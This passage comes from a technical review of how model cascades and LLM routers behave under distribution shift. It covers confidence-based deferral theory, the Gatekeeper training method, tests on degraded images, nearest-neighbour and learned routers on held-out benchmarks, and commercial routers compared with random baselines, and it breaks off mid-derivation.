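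The same researchers also tested whether feedback helps by offering each model nine coding jobs in a row, chosen so that it could do half of them. The model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet's ranking of the jobs did not improve. In effect, its failures had raised its threshold for accepting a job. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. All of these models have since been replaced, and current ones may behave differently.

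A model's stated confidence may leave out information about its accuracy that its hidden states contain. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction for stated confidence in the hidden states was nearly orthogonal to the direction that predicted accuracy, with a cosine below 0.04. The wording of the question may be part of the problem. Across 12 models and 38 tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own ability and of the effort a task required predicted success better than their stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks.

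Developers can also train models to state their confidence. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trained models to give a confidence before each answer and found generally good calibration and ranking, including on code and factual questions outside the training domain. Probes and separate correctness predictors did not consistently keep their calibration gains on those questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. Calibration also improved on GPQA (difficult science questions) and TriviaQA, but rival methods sometimes ranked the answers slightly better.

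## What goes wrong when a cascade meets unfamiliar inputs?

A cascade's accuracy depends on both models and on the confidence score used to choose between them. Unfamiliar inputs can make any of the three less reliable. In a 2026 study of small photographs, noise made the score unreliable while the stronger model was still useful. On a harder set of photographs, severe noise left both models so inaccurate that deferring hardly helped. When images degraded gradually, the small model deferred fewer of them even as the cascade made more mistakes.

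Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Few tests cover language-model cascades under shift, and those tests don't measure the effect of keeping an old threshold.

### When a call to the second model is worth its cost

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible deferral rule for two fixed models. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability that the first model is right on input $x$, and $p_2(x)$ the same for the second. Let $c$ be the cost of calling the second model, in units of accuracy. With $c = 0.1$, a call is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. The aim is to minimise errors and costs together:

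$$
R = P(\text{accept, first model wrong}) + P(\text{defer, second model wrong}) + c\,P(\text{defer})
$$

For a single input, accepting adds $1 - p_1(x)$ to this total and deferring adds $1 - p_2(x) + c$. The rule can choose separately for each input, so the total is lowest when it always takes the smaller of the two. It should therefore defer when

$$
p_2(x) - p_1(x) > c
$$

An operator who has a limit on the number of calls rather than a price should use the same rule, setting $c$ so that the calls just fit within the limit.

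A confidence threshold uses only $p_1$, so it defers the inputs on which the first model is weak. The best rule defers those on which the second model is sufficiently better than the first. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the two rules give the same accuracy at every deferral rate if $p_1$ and $p_1 - p_2$ put the inputs in the same order. This holds when the second model is equally accurate on all inputs. It also holds when the second model's accuracy rises more slowly than the first's from hard inputs to easy ones, because deferring still helps most on the hard ones.

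In the made-up example below, a shift breaks this condition without changing the first model. Before the shift, the second model is right 95% of the time on each of the four inputs. Afterwards, input A is too degraded for the second model to do better than the first.

| Input | First model right | Second model right, before | Gain from deferring, before | Second model right, after | Gain from deferring, after |
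|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Suppose the first model's confidence equals its chance of being right. With a penalty of 0.10 per deferral, the best rule before the shift defers A, B and C, and so does a confidence threshold of 0.8. After the shift, the best rule defers only B and C, but the threshold still defers A, which wastes a call.

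The damage is greater if the budget allows only one call for the four inputs. The confidence rule uses it on A, and average accuracy stays at 60%. Deferring B would have raised it to 71%, and even deferring an input at random would have raised it to 65% on average. Better calibration of the first model can't help, since its confidence is already perfect.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows that a score's advantage over random deferral splits into two AUROC terms. For the average advantage over all deferral rates, such a split works out as

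$$
G = a_1(1-a_1)\big(A_1 - \tfrac12\big) - a_2(1-a_2)\big(A_2 - \tfrac12\big)
$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two models' accuracies. $A_1$ is the AUROC of the first model's confidence for predicting its own correctness, and $A_2$ is the AUROC of that same confidence for predicting the second model's correctness. A high $A_2$ is bad, because it means that the score picks out inputs that are hard for both models. In the example, $A_1$ is 0.76 throughout, but $A_2$ rises from 0.50 to 0.86 after the shift. The average advantage over random deferral falls from 6.3 percentage points to 0.2.

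Bouchard also simulated confidence scores that ranked answers well and reflected only whether the current model was right. With these scores, cascades of more than two models beat two-model ones on four of five benchmarks. But adding models didn't improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons that used real scores.

### What the 2023 paper proves about shift

The best rule and the same-order condition are theorems about the true probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. (The proof of the condition shows only that the same order gives the same accuracy, but the converse also holds, apart from ties.) A real cascade has only an estimate of $p_1$, such as MaxProb, so confidence can fail for two reasons. It may estimate the first model's accuracy poorly, or it may estimate it well but rank inputs differently from the gain.

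Jitkrittum and colleagues argue in one paragraph that probabilities that are reasonable for the training data may carry over poorly to other data, and they illustrate this with an experiment. They do not prove a theorem that deferral fails under distribution shift. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, cite the work for the statement that simple scores can fail under shift, which is accurate as long as "can" means that it happened in an experiment.

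The experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers kept 500 training images for each of the "head" classes and only 50 for each of the others, then trained a small and a large network on this unbalanced set. They tested both networks on the usual balanced test set. With 25 head classes, the other 75 made up about 23% of the training images and 75% of the test images. This is label shift, because the proportions of the classes changed between training and testing but no new classes appeared.

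With balanced training data, deferral rules that took the larger network into account did little or no better than confidence-based deferral, but they outperformed it as the imbalance grew. The larger network was better than the small one on the rare classes, so the gain from deferring depended on the class as well as on the small network's confidence. The published curves cover every deferral rate, so they show how well the score orders the images, but not how a threshold set before the shift would perform after it.

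Another of their experiments may be a better guide to unfamiliar inputs, though they present it as a separate problem. The first model was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The second was trained on every dog image in the training set but only 2% or 4% of the other images. A confidence threshold sent the second model many hard non-dog images, on which it did worse than the first. A strong general model is in much the same position when users ask about a subject outside its training.

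Checking the second model's confidence isn't a reliable solution. It requires calling that model, and a version trained only on dogs was sometimes highly confident on images without dogs.

### Rules that learn when to defer

If the first model's confidence doesn't track the gain from deferring, developers can train a separate predictor to estimate that gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues used a small neural network whose inputs were the first model's ten highest probabilities, the entropy of its probabilities and the class it predicted. Because these inputs all come from the first model, the system can decide whether to defer without calling the second. In the version that did best under shift, the training target was 1 if only the first model was right, −1 if only the second was right and 0 otherwise (or with the signs reversed).

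Learned deferral rules outperformed confidence-based deferral when the second model was a specialist, when some training labels were random, and when the class frequencies shifted. The random labels are a useful comparison for badly degraded inputs because neither model can get such cases right. The rule therefore learns to leave them with the first model instead of calling the second.

For CIFAR-100, Jitkrittum and colleagues fitted the deferral rule on 5,000 held-out images but do not state whether the classes were balanced. Soen and colleagues, who followed their set-up, used 50 images from each of the 100 classes, so their rule was fitted on the same balanced distribution as the test set. The original rule may well have been too.

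In that case the learned rule had 5,000 labelled examples of the new conditions to learn from, while confidence-based deferral had none. The result is still useful to a developer who can collect and label such examples, but it is weak evidence of how a rule fitted before an unexpected shift would perform. Because the rule takes the first model's predicted class as an input, it can learn that certain predictions are unreliable, which may no longer be true after the next change. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a bound on how far a learned rule falls short of the best one, but the bound applies only to data like the held-out sample.

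Learned deferral rules can also overfit without any distribution shift. When the dog specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its errors were harder to predict, and a learned rule did well on its training data but failed on the test set, even though its network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. Soen and colleagues found that the same kind of rule failed badly on images of colon tissue when the second model specialised in three of nine tissue classes. They suggest that overfitting was the cause.

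On ordinary CIFAR-100, the learned rule offered no gain over confidence. In one of Soen and colleagues' tests, with half of the images deferred, accuracy was 68.2% with confidence and 67.9% with the learned rule. Their own method trains a predictor to distinguish inputs that suit the first model from those that suit the second. It beat confidence on all the altered datasets and failed less often than the other learned rules, but its training images also came from the clean distribution used for testing.

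### Training the small model to be unsure

Gatekeeper changes the small model and leaves the deferral rule alone. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, start with a small model that has already learned its task and then train it further with a two-part loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{incorrect}}
$$

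The first part of the loss applies to examples that the model gets right and pushes its probability for the right answer towards 1. The second part applies to examples that it gets wrong and pushes its probabilities towards an even spread. If a classifier with ten classes mistakes a cat for a dog, training moves it towards 10% on each class, without teaching it that the picture shows a cat. For a language model, the loss treats every token the same way.

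Setting $\alpha$ low puts most of the weight on lowering confidence in wrong answers, which separates right answers from wrong ones better but makes the small model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as the model unlearning the harder cases.

They measure deferral with a score called $s_d$. It compares the cascade's accuracy with that of random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, and divides the difference by the one that perfect deferral would achieve:

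$$
s_d = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(\text{acc}_{\text{real}}(r) - \text{acc}_{\text{random}}(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(\text{acc}_{\text{ideal}}(r) - \text{acc}_{\text{random}}(r)\big)\,dr}
$$

Here $r$ is the deferral rate. A score of 1 means the small model defers exactly the right cases first, and a score of 0 means its choices are no better than random.

Gatekeeper uses the small model's mistakes on its source data for training. The loss does not directly lower confidence on blurred or noisy images unless the training data contains some, so whether the benefit of training carries over to such images needs to be tested.

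### Noise, blur and gradual degradation

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann tested cascades on degraded images in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*. They built one Gatekeeper cascade for CIFAR-100 and one for the ten-class CIFAR-10. In each, a small convolutional network deferred to a larger one, ResNet-18, when its highest class probability was below 0.7. They trained both cascades only on clean images, then tested them on images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions such as JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. They also tested them on 30-frame sequences in which an image degrades step by step.

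The accuracies below are for the whole cascade. Most of the figures for altered images are approximate, and the ranges cover either the five severities or the different kinds of degradation.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 0.922 | 0.744 |
| Accuracy under weather effects | 0.75–0.90 | 0.42–0.68 |
| Accuracy under noise | 0.38–0.58 | 0.10–0.46 |
| Accuracy under gradual degradation | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.59 |
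| Deferral rate on clean images | 0.505 | 0.787 |
| Deferral rate under gradual degradation | 0.34–0.39 | 0.59–0.62 |

In the CIFAR-10 noise tests, the confidence score failed before the large model did. At the mildest level of noise, the large model was still right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%. (Mitra and colleagues print the gap as 27 percentage points, but it is 17.) But $s_d$ fell from 0.686 on clean images to about 0.35 under noise, which means the small model had become much worse at choosing which images to pass on. They estimate that better deferral could have recovered about 19 points of accuracy.

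That estimate is rough at best. At the mildest noise, deferring every image would have added only 17 points to the small model's accuracy, so the 19 points presumably come from heavier noise or an average. The cascade's accuracy under noise was at most about 0.58, which is puzzling because the small model alone reached 0.67 at the mildest level. Random deferral at that level would have landed between 0.67 and 0.84, and a positive $s_d$ means that deferral was better than random on average. These numbers can't easily all be right, but the fall in $s_d$ doesn't depend on them.

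Separate evidence indicates that corrupting images makes a cascade worse at dividing them between its models. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a small and a large ImageNet model, then deferred an image to the large model if validation data showed that it had a big enough advantage over the small one at the small model's level of confidence. The paper measured the share of the accuracy gap between the models that the cascade closes, averaged over all deferral budgets. Random deferral scores 0.5.

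| | Noise | Motion blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Severity 3 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Severity 5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

On clean images the score was 0.80. In the heaviest fog, the cascade kept only about a seventh of its clean-image advantage over random deferral, and in the heaviest noise it kept a little under half. Hao and colleagues conclude that the method is robust because even the worst result is above 0.5, which is a generous reading of these losses. At severity 1 the cascade lost almost nothing, so mild corruption seems to be much less of a problem here than it was for the CIFAR-10 cascade.

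The second kind of failure appeared in the CIFAR-100 noise tests. At high severity, both models classified fewer than 10% of images correctly. This was still better than the 1% expected from guessing, but the large model no longer had a useful advantage, so even perfect confidence scores couldn't have fixed the cascade. The value of $s_d$ also means little here, because it is divided by the difference between ideal and random deferral, which is very small.

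Mitra and colleagues suggest that the number of classes indicates which failure to expect. With ten classes, the confidence score fails first, and with 100, both models fail. It's reasonable to guess that harder tasks leave less margin, but the evidence comes from two datasets with one pair of models each, and nobody repeated the training with different random seeds.

The third failure occurred under gradual degradation, when the cascade deferred less often on both datasets even as accuracy dropped. Of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it deferred about 5,050 when they were clean and between 3,400 and 3,900 when they were degrading. The small network's confidence evidently exceeded the 0.7 threshold more often, even though the images were harder to recognise.

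Mitra and colleagues also report that, under weather effects, the cascade's prediction changed from one frame to the next 67% less often on CIFAR-10 and 76% less often on CIFAR-100. They warn against reading this apparent steadiness as robustness, since the cascade was mostly relying more on its weaker model. The finding is less firm than the fall in deferral because the comparison is unclear. They don't explain which clean sequence they used as the baseline, and the prediction for a clean image repeated 30 times would never change.

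These results may not hold for other Gatekeeper settings. The corruption tests used $\alpha = 0.9$, which gave the highest accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, that setting barely improved $s_d$ over the untuned small model (0.686 against 0.674). With $\alpha = 0.1$, $s_d$ was 0.861, but the cascade was right on only 58% of clean images. A setting in between might keep more of its deferral quality under noise, but the study doesn't cover that.

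### Too much deferral and too little

The rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues allows the two mistakes to be compared. Deferring a case that the system should have kept loses $c - (p_2 - p_1)$, and keeping a case that it should have deferred loses $(p_2 - p_1) - c$. If the second model is at least as good as the first on that input, an unnecessary deferral loses at most $c$, while a missed deferral can lose far more. In the four-input example, deferring A after the shift loses 0.10, while failing to defer B loses 0.35.

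So with a reliable second model, too much deferral is mainly a matter of money. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, a paper on cascades with statistical guarantees, write the expected cost per query as

$$
\text{cost} = c_1 + c_2 \times \text{deferral rate}
$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are now the prices of running each model. Always using the large model costs $c_2$, so the cascade is cheaper only if it accepts more than a share $c_1/c_2$ of the queries itself. In their example, the prices are 1 and 2.7. With a deferral rate of 20%, a query costs 1.54 on average, a saving of 43%. If unfamiliar inputs pushed the rate up to 70%, it would cost 2.89, which is more than using the large model alone.

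The limit is less strict when the small model is very cheap. If it costs a hundredth as much as the large one, the cascade saves money as long as it accepts the small model's answer on more than 1% of queries. A shift could still multiply the bill, but the operator would rarely pay more than without a cascade.

Deferral can replace a right answer with a wrong one if the next model is weaker on that case. Dou and colleagues say that deferring can't itself cause an error, because the system only commits one when it accepts an answer. That is correct for counting errors at each stage, but it leaves out the right answers lost by deferring. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example of such losses in cascades of models that check text for false or unsupported statements. The cascades start with the strongest model and pass its least confident cases to others.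 For three of the five types of case, accuracy was highest when the first model deferred 20–30% of them, and higher rates eventually reduced it. For another type, every tested amount of deferral made the results worse. The best rate therefore depends on the type of case, so a change in the mix of cases could make a well-chosen rate too high even if none of the models changed.

Too little deferral lowers accuracy without raising costs. In the gradual-degradation tests, the cascade would have looked more efficient because it made fewer calls to the large network. An operator who monitored costs and the steadiness of predictions would have seen both appear to improve while accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%.

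It is impossible to tell how much energy the missed calls to the large model saved. Mitra and colleagues report that the cascade cut emissions tenfold on clean CIFAR-100 images compared with the large model alone. But it deferred 79% of those images, so it should have used at least 79% as much energy as the large model. Their figures also put its energy use below that of the small model alone.

### What is known about language-model cascades

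Jitkrittum and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models for later work. Since then, researchers have shown that confidence-based cascades of language models work on familiar data. Choosing from eight models and nine deferral scores, Bouchard built two-model cascades that beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on five benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues applied Gatekeeper to Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and improved deferral on exam questions and mathematics problems. Both studies used separate parts of the same datasets for training and testing, so neither tested deferral under shift.

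Hao and colleagues tested a language cascade under shift, using an adversarial version of the MMLU exam questions. The cascade clearly outperformed random deferral across the range of budgets. This is encouraging, but it shows only that ordering inputs by confidence was still useful. Adversarial multiple-choice questions are also a fairly narrow kind of shift. The main language experiments paired Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are well behind current models.

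Two of the abstention experiments described earlier suggest how a cascade with a fixed threshold might fail. When thresholds were moved from MMLU to ARC, two models answered nothing, so a cascade built on either would have run both its small and large models on every question. When scores were converted using TriviaQA, too many wrong answers passed the threshold on PopQA, and a cascade would have returned them without calling the large model. Neither experiment included a larger model to defer to, so they don't show how many of the errors it would have corrected.

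Dou and colleagues say that developers have to retune the threshold for each pair of models and each domain. The rest of the evidence is consistent with this, but none of these studies measured what happens to a language-model cascade when developers don't retune it. A direct test would fix the threshold on one task, move the cascade to another, and record the deferral rate. It would also run the large model on the cases the cascade did not defer, because the cascade's own records don't show which errors on those cases the large model would have fixed.

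## Why do routers lose their advantage on unseen kinds of query?

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, so it can use only the prompt. Most leading routers compare the prompt with earlier ones for which developers recorded how well each model did. On familiar benchmarks, this comparison mainly identifies which benchmark the prompt comes from, which is often enough to pick a suitable model. On an unseen kind of query, the most similar earlier prompts tend to come from one other benchmark, where different models may be the best choice. In 2026, researchers tested a nearest-neighbour router on unseen kinds of query in two large collections of prompts, and it did no better than always using one model.

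Distribution shift explains only part of routers' disappointing results. Routers often gain little on familiar queries too. In a test that was not designed to use unfamiliar queries, six commercial routers did no better than a random choice between two good models.

### Estimating success and cost from similar prompts

A router that cares about cost gives each model $m$ an estimated utility for the prompt $x$ and picks the model with the highest one:

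$$
\hat{u}(x, m) = \hat{r}(x, m) - \lambda\,\hat{c}(x, m)
$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the estimated chance that the model answers correctly, $\hat{c}$ is the estimated cost of its answer, and $\lambda$ is the cost penalty. If costs are in US cents and $\lambda$ is 0.1, an extra cent is worth spending only if it raises $\hat{r}$ by at least ten percentage points.

A nearest-neighbour router makes both estimates from similar earlier prompts. It uses an embedding model to turn each prompt into a long list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the $k$ earlier prompts whose lists are closest to the new prompt's and averages each model's recorded successes and costs on them.

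Suppose a user asks for a program that calculates compound interest. The router's records contain many word problems about interest but no programming tasks, so the request's four nearest neighbours are all word problems. The numbers below are made up and use $\lambda = 0.1$.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the four word problems | 75% | 100% |
| Average cost on them | 0.1 cents | 3 cents |
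| Estimated utility | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| True success rate on such programs | 30% | 90% |
| True average cost | 0.3 cents | 4 cents |
| True utility | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The router picks the small model, which would have been the right choice for a word problem. For the program, this choice loses 0.23 in utility because the router's success and cost estimates describe a different kind of task. The developers would need to add programming tasks to the records, rather than more word problems, and for each one they would have to run every model and check the answer.

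This simple router is a reasonable stand-in for more elaborate ones. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that nearest-neighbour routers can beat complex learned ones. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routing methods on a shared collection of 21 datasets and 33 models. The leading methods for choosing among small models scored about the same, including one that mainly sorts prompts into clusters and trains no neural network.

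### What routers pick up on familiar benchmarks

Li and colleagues also compared the leading routers with a lookup table that sends every question in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. The routers scored close to the table. This suggests that much of their gain comes from recognising the type of question, such as mathematics or code, and little from telling apart questions of the same type. The routers did poorly on questions that few models could answer. When at most three of the 20 small models were right, two of the best routers picked a correct one 23–25% of the time, compared with at most 15% for a random pick.

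Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, examined the neighbours to find the reason. They used two datasets that record many models' success and cost on the same prompts. RouterBench has 34,771 prompts from seven benchmarks, with results for 11 models, and SPROUT has 43,887 prompts from six benchmarks, with results for 13. The models are old (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the newest), but this matters less here than in a comparison of the models.

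When the router's records included every benchmark, nearest-neighbour routing was close to a lookup by benchmark, because most of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own benchmark. The share was 95.5% on RouterBench and 97.3% on SPROUT, compared with about 30% for neighbours picked at random. Torti and colleagues averaged utility over 13 cost penalties, ranging from zero to a penalty so high that cheap models nearly always win. On RouterBench, the router scored 0.7282, a lookup by benchmark scored 0.7212, and always using the best single model scored 0.6994.

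A finer lookup, which also used the question's subject where the benchmark labels it, came within 0.0054 of the router on RouterBench and 0.0065 on SPROUT. Yet the two chose different models for 29% of the prompts on RouterBench and 48% on SPROUT. So the router made many choices that depended on the individual prompt, but they gained very little on average.

Most of nearest-neighbour routing's lead over the best single model came from saving money. With no cost penalty, it scored 0.7925 on the familiar RouterBench prompts, compared with 0.7922 for the single model. With a penalty of 50 per dollar, the scores were 0.7279 and 0.6537.

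### One other benchmark supplies most of the neighbours

Torti and colleagues then removed one benchmark at a time from the records and routed that benchmark's prompts using the remaining records. On average, a single remaining benchmark supplied 78.4% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT.

This would be harmless if that benchmark were a good guide to the missing one. To check, the researchers used each remaining benchmark separately to predict the differences in utility between models, and noted which one gave the most accurate predictions. They did this for every held-out benchmark and cost penalty. The benchmark with the most neighbours also gave the most accurate predictions in 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. Picking a benchmark at random would have succeeded in about 15 or 16 cases on each. The cases overlap heavily, since RouterBench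 has only seven held-out benchmarks and SPROUT only six, so the RouterBench result doesn't show that similarity does worse than chance, but there is no sign that it does much better.

On held-out benchmarks, the router lost its lead over the best single model. It scored 0.6615 on RouterBench, against 0.6618 for the single model, and 0.7529 on SPROUT, against 0.7575. For each held-out benchmark and each cost penalty, the single model was the one with the highest utility on the other benchmarks, so it was not chosen with hindsight.

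With no cost penalty, none of the routers that Torti and colleagues tested beat the best single model on held-out benchmarks, including those with the improvements described below. Several matched it to four decimal places on RouterBench, presumably because they sent it every prompt. To beat it on accuracy, a router has to identify prompts on which the strongest model fails and a weaker one succeeds. Such prompts exist, since a perfect choice for every prompt would have raised accuracy on RouterBench from 0.79 to 0.92. Some of the weaker models' successes may be luck, though, because the collections hold only one answer per model and prompt, and a model that succeeded once might fail on a second attempt.

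### Changing what counts as similar

Torti and colleagues next replaced the text embeddings with hidden states and kept the same routing rules. They ran each prompt through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and used the last token's hidden state to represent the prompt. They used these hidden states to compare prompts when choosing among other models, whereas the probes discussed earlier predict whether a model will itself succeed. The table gives average utility over the 13 cost penalties.

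| Method | RouterBench, familiar | RouterBench, held out | SPROUT, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6994 | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, text embeddings | 0.7282 | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 0.7352 | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Family Adaptation, text embeddings | 0.7211 | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Family Adaptation, hidden states | 0.7217 | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

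Using hidden states raised the nearest-neighbour score by only 0.007 on familiar RouterBench prompts, but by 0.039 on held-out benchmarks. With them, the router's lead over the best single model was about the same on held-out benchmarks as on familiar prompts. Li and colleagues found that the choice of embedding model hardly mattered, but their test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, which may have hidden differences that appear on unseen kinds of query.

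Hidden states seem to help mainly by matching prompts that call for the same answer format. On RouterBench, 76.4% of a held-out prompt's neighbours shared its format (multiple-choice or free-form) when text embeddings were used, compared with 99.9% for hidden states. On SPROUT the share rose from 58.9% to 90.2%. In the compound-interest example, a text embedding finds prompts on the same topic, but routing needs to take into account that the answer will be a program.

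To test this explanation, the researchers kept the text embeddings but allowed only neighbours with the right format. The router then scored 0.6974 on RouterBench, recovering about nine tenths of the gain from hidden states, and 0.7584 on SPROUT, recovering only about a quarter. Nobody has identified what the hidden states capture besides format. The restriction also changed which benchmarks the neighbours came from, so even the RouterBench improvement can't be credited to format alone.

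On RouterBench, most of the gain came from better cost estimates, while on SPROUT nearly all of it came from better success estimates. Taking only the cost estimates from the hidden states raised the RouterBench score from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while taking only the success estimates raised it to 0.6754. The RouterBench result fits the explanation from format, since a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter and a free-form one can run to pages.

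Family Adaptation, the researchers' own method, avoids relying on one neighbouring benchmark. It trains a classifier to recognise the familiar benchmarks and uses the classifier's probabilities as weights. If the classifier gives a new prompt a 60% probability of belonging to one benchmark and 40% to another, the router averages each model's overall results on the two in those proportions. With text embeddings, the method did slightly worse than nearest neighbours on familiar prompts and much better on held-out ones, at least on RouterBench. It ignores differences between prompts within a benchmark, but those had contributed little.

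Patel, Jali and colleagues (2025), in *ProxRouter*, proposed a related remedy. They had found that a nearest-neighbour router lost up to 15% of its accuracy on unseen tasks, at a given cost, compared with a router that had those tasks in its records. Their method also averages over several sources of evidence, which may be single prompts or clusters of them. It gives source $i$ the weight

$$
w_i \propto p_i\, e^{-\phi_i/\tau}
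$$

where $\phi_i$ grows with the distance from the new prompt to the source, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The starting weight $p_i$ is larger for big, compact clusters, whose averages are more reliable. Suppose two clusters have equal starting weights, $\phi$ is 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other, and $\tau$ is 0.2. The closer cluster then gets 73% of the weight and the other 27%. An ordinary clustering router would give the closer one everything, and a slight rewording that moved the prompt across the boundary would switch its estimates completely.

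Patel and colleagues report that this improved routing on unseen tasks without harming it on familiar ones. Torti and colleagues tested the clustering version with text embeddings. It beat the best single model on held-out RouterBench benchmarks (0.6764) but not on SPROUT (0.7483). Such mixed results are to be expected, because the method changes how the router weights its evidence but still uses text similarity to determine what is relevant. With hidden states instead of text embeddings, the same method beat the best single model on both collections.

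Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (2025) trained an embedding to reflect which models answer a prompt correctly and at what price, then used a nearest-neighbour lookup, and reports strong results on unfamiliar prompts. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) used hidden states to decide when to pass a query from a small model to a larger one. Its routers beat the best alternative by a relative 16.68% on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Their advantage was modest when the system could make only a few calls to the larger model, because the router then only had to pick out the obviously hard queries.

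Hidden states don't always help. One clustering router, Avengers-Pro, did slightly worse with them on held-out RouterBench benchmarks. Torti and colleagues compared only one text-embedding model with one language model, and they chose layer 21 after exploring RouterBench, so SPROUT is the cleaner test.

### Three learned routers on held-out tasks

An earlier comparison shows how far a learned router can fall behind a single model. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained routers on five tasks, including school mathematics, exam questions and factual questions (Natural Questions), and tested them on three others: writing short Python programs (MBPP), choosing the most sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag), and answering factual questions (HotpotQA).

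Two of the routers, RouterDC and GraphRouter, need every model's result on every training prompt. The researchers' own router, BaRP, was trained with bandit feedback, meaning that it picked one model for each training prompt and received only that model's score and cost. This is all the feedback a deployed router would normally get. The scores below are percentages.

| | Average, five familiar tasks | Average, three held-out tasks | MBPP | HellaSwag | HotpotQA |
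|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest model | 70.9 | 64.5 | 68.6 | 84.0 | 40.9 |
| RouterDC | 63.7 | 44.6 | 39.1 | 69.6 | 25.0 |
| GraphRouter | 65.4 | 52.5 | 64.3 | 70.9 | 22.2 |
| BaRP | 73.6 | 66.1 | 68.2 | 83.7 | 46.3 |

RouterDC and GraphRouter scored 7 and 5 points below the largest model on familiar tasks, and the shift to held-out tasks widened those gaps to 20 and 12 points. Their lower cost doesn't justify these gaps, because over all eight tasks BaRP cost half as much as GraphRouter, about 60% as much as RouterDC and a seventh as much as the largest model.

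BaRP kept a lead of 1.6 points on the held-out tasks, but all of it came from HotpotQA. On the other two tasks it was slightly behind the largest model. Among the familiar tasks, its only big lead was on Natural Questions (43.0 against 29.2), which also consists of factual questions. BaRP may have learned which models are good at factual questions and applied that to HotpotQA, in which case HotpotQA was less unfamiliar than its held-out status suggests.

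It is also unclear whether bandit training is why BaRP generalises better. BaRP differs from the other two routers in architecture and objective as well as feedback, and seeing fewer results during training is not an obvious reason to generalise better. A fairer test would train the same network once with bandit feedback and once with every model's results, then compare the two on held-out tasks.

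### Commercial routers and a random choice between two models

In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) at the company Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. The routers came from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, Not Diamond, vLLM, Nadir and Orca. The 800 test queries covered eight categories, including coding, mathematics, office work, tool use and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

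Wang and colleagues compared commercial routers with a baseline that chose randomly between the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash and the expensive Claude Opus 5, regardless of the query. For each router, they set the baseline's probability of choosing Opus so that the average costs matched. None of the 14 settings beat the baseline. They fell short by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, and the shortfall was statistically significant in 13 of them.

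Much of the explanation is that the baseline chose at random between two very good models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less. The random choice was right 81.2% of the time at $10 per thousand queries, while the most accurate commercial setting reached 81.1% at $120. Some of the routers did not offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a second comparison limited the random choice to models each router could have used. Five settings then roughly tied with the random choice, and the other nine were still worse.

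Distribution shift probably has little to do with this. The queries came from public benchmarks, which the companies may well have used in development, and the study didn't compare the commercial routers on familiar and unfamiliar queries. vLLM's router was the only one certain to have seen similar queries, because Wang and colleagues had fitted it on 2,508 training queries from the same eight categories. It still finished one point behind the random choice, within the margin of error.

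The results say more about how little there is to gain from routing between two such models. Suppose that a model with capability $\theta$ answers a query of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta - d)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Wang and colleagues found that this simple formula fits their 26 models well. Calling a stronger model, with capability $\theta_1$, instead of a weaker one, with capability $\theta_2$, then raises the chance of a right answer by

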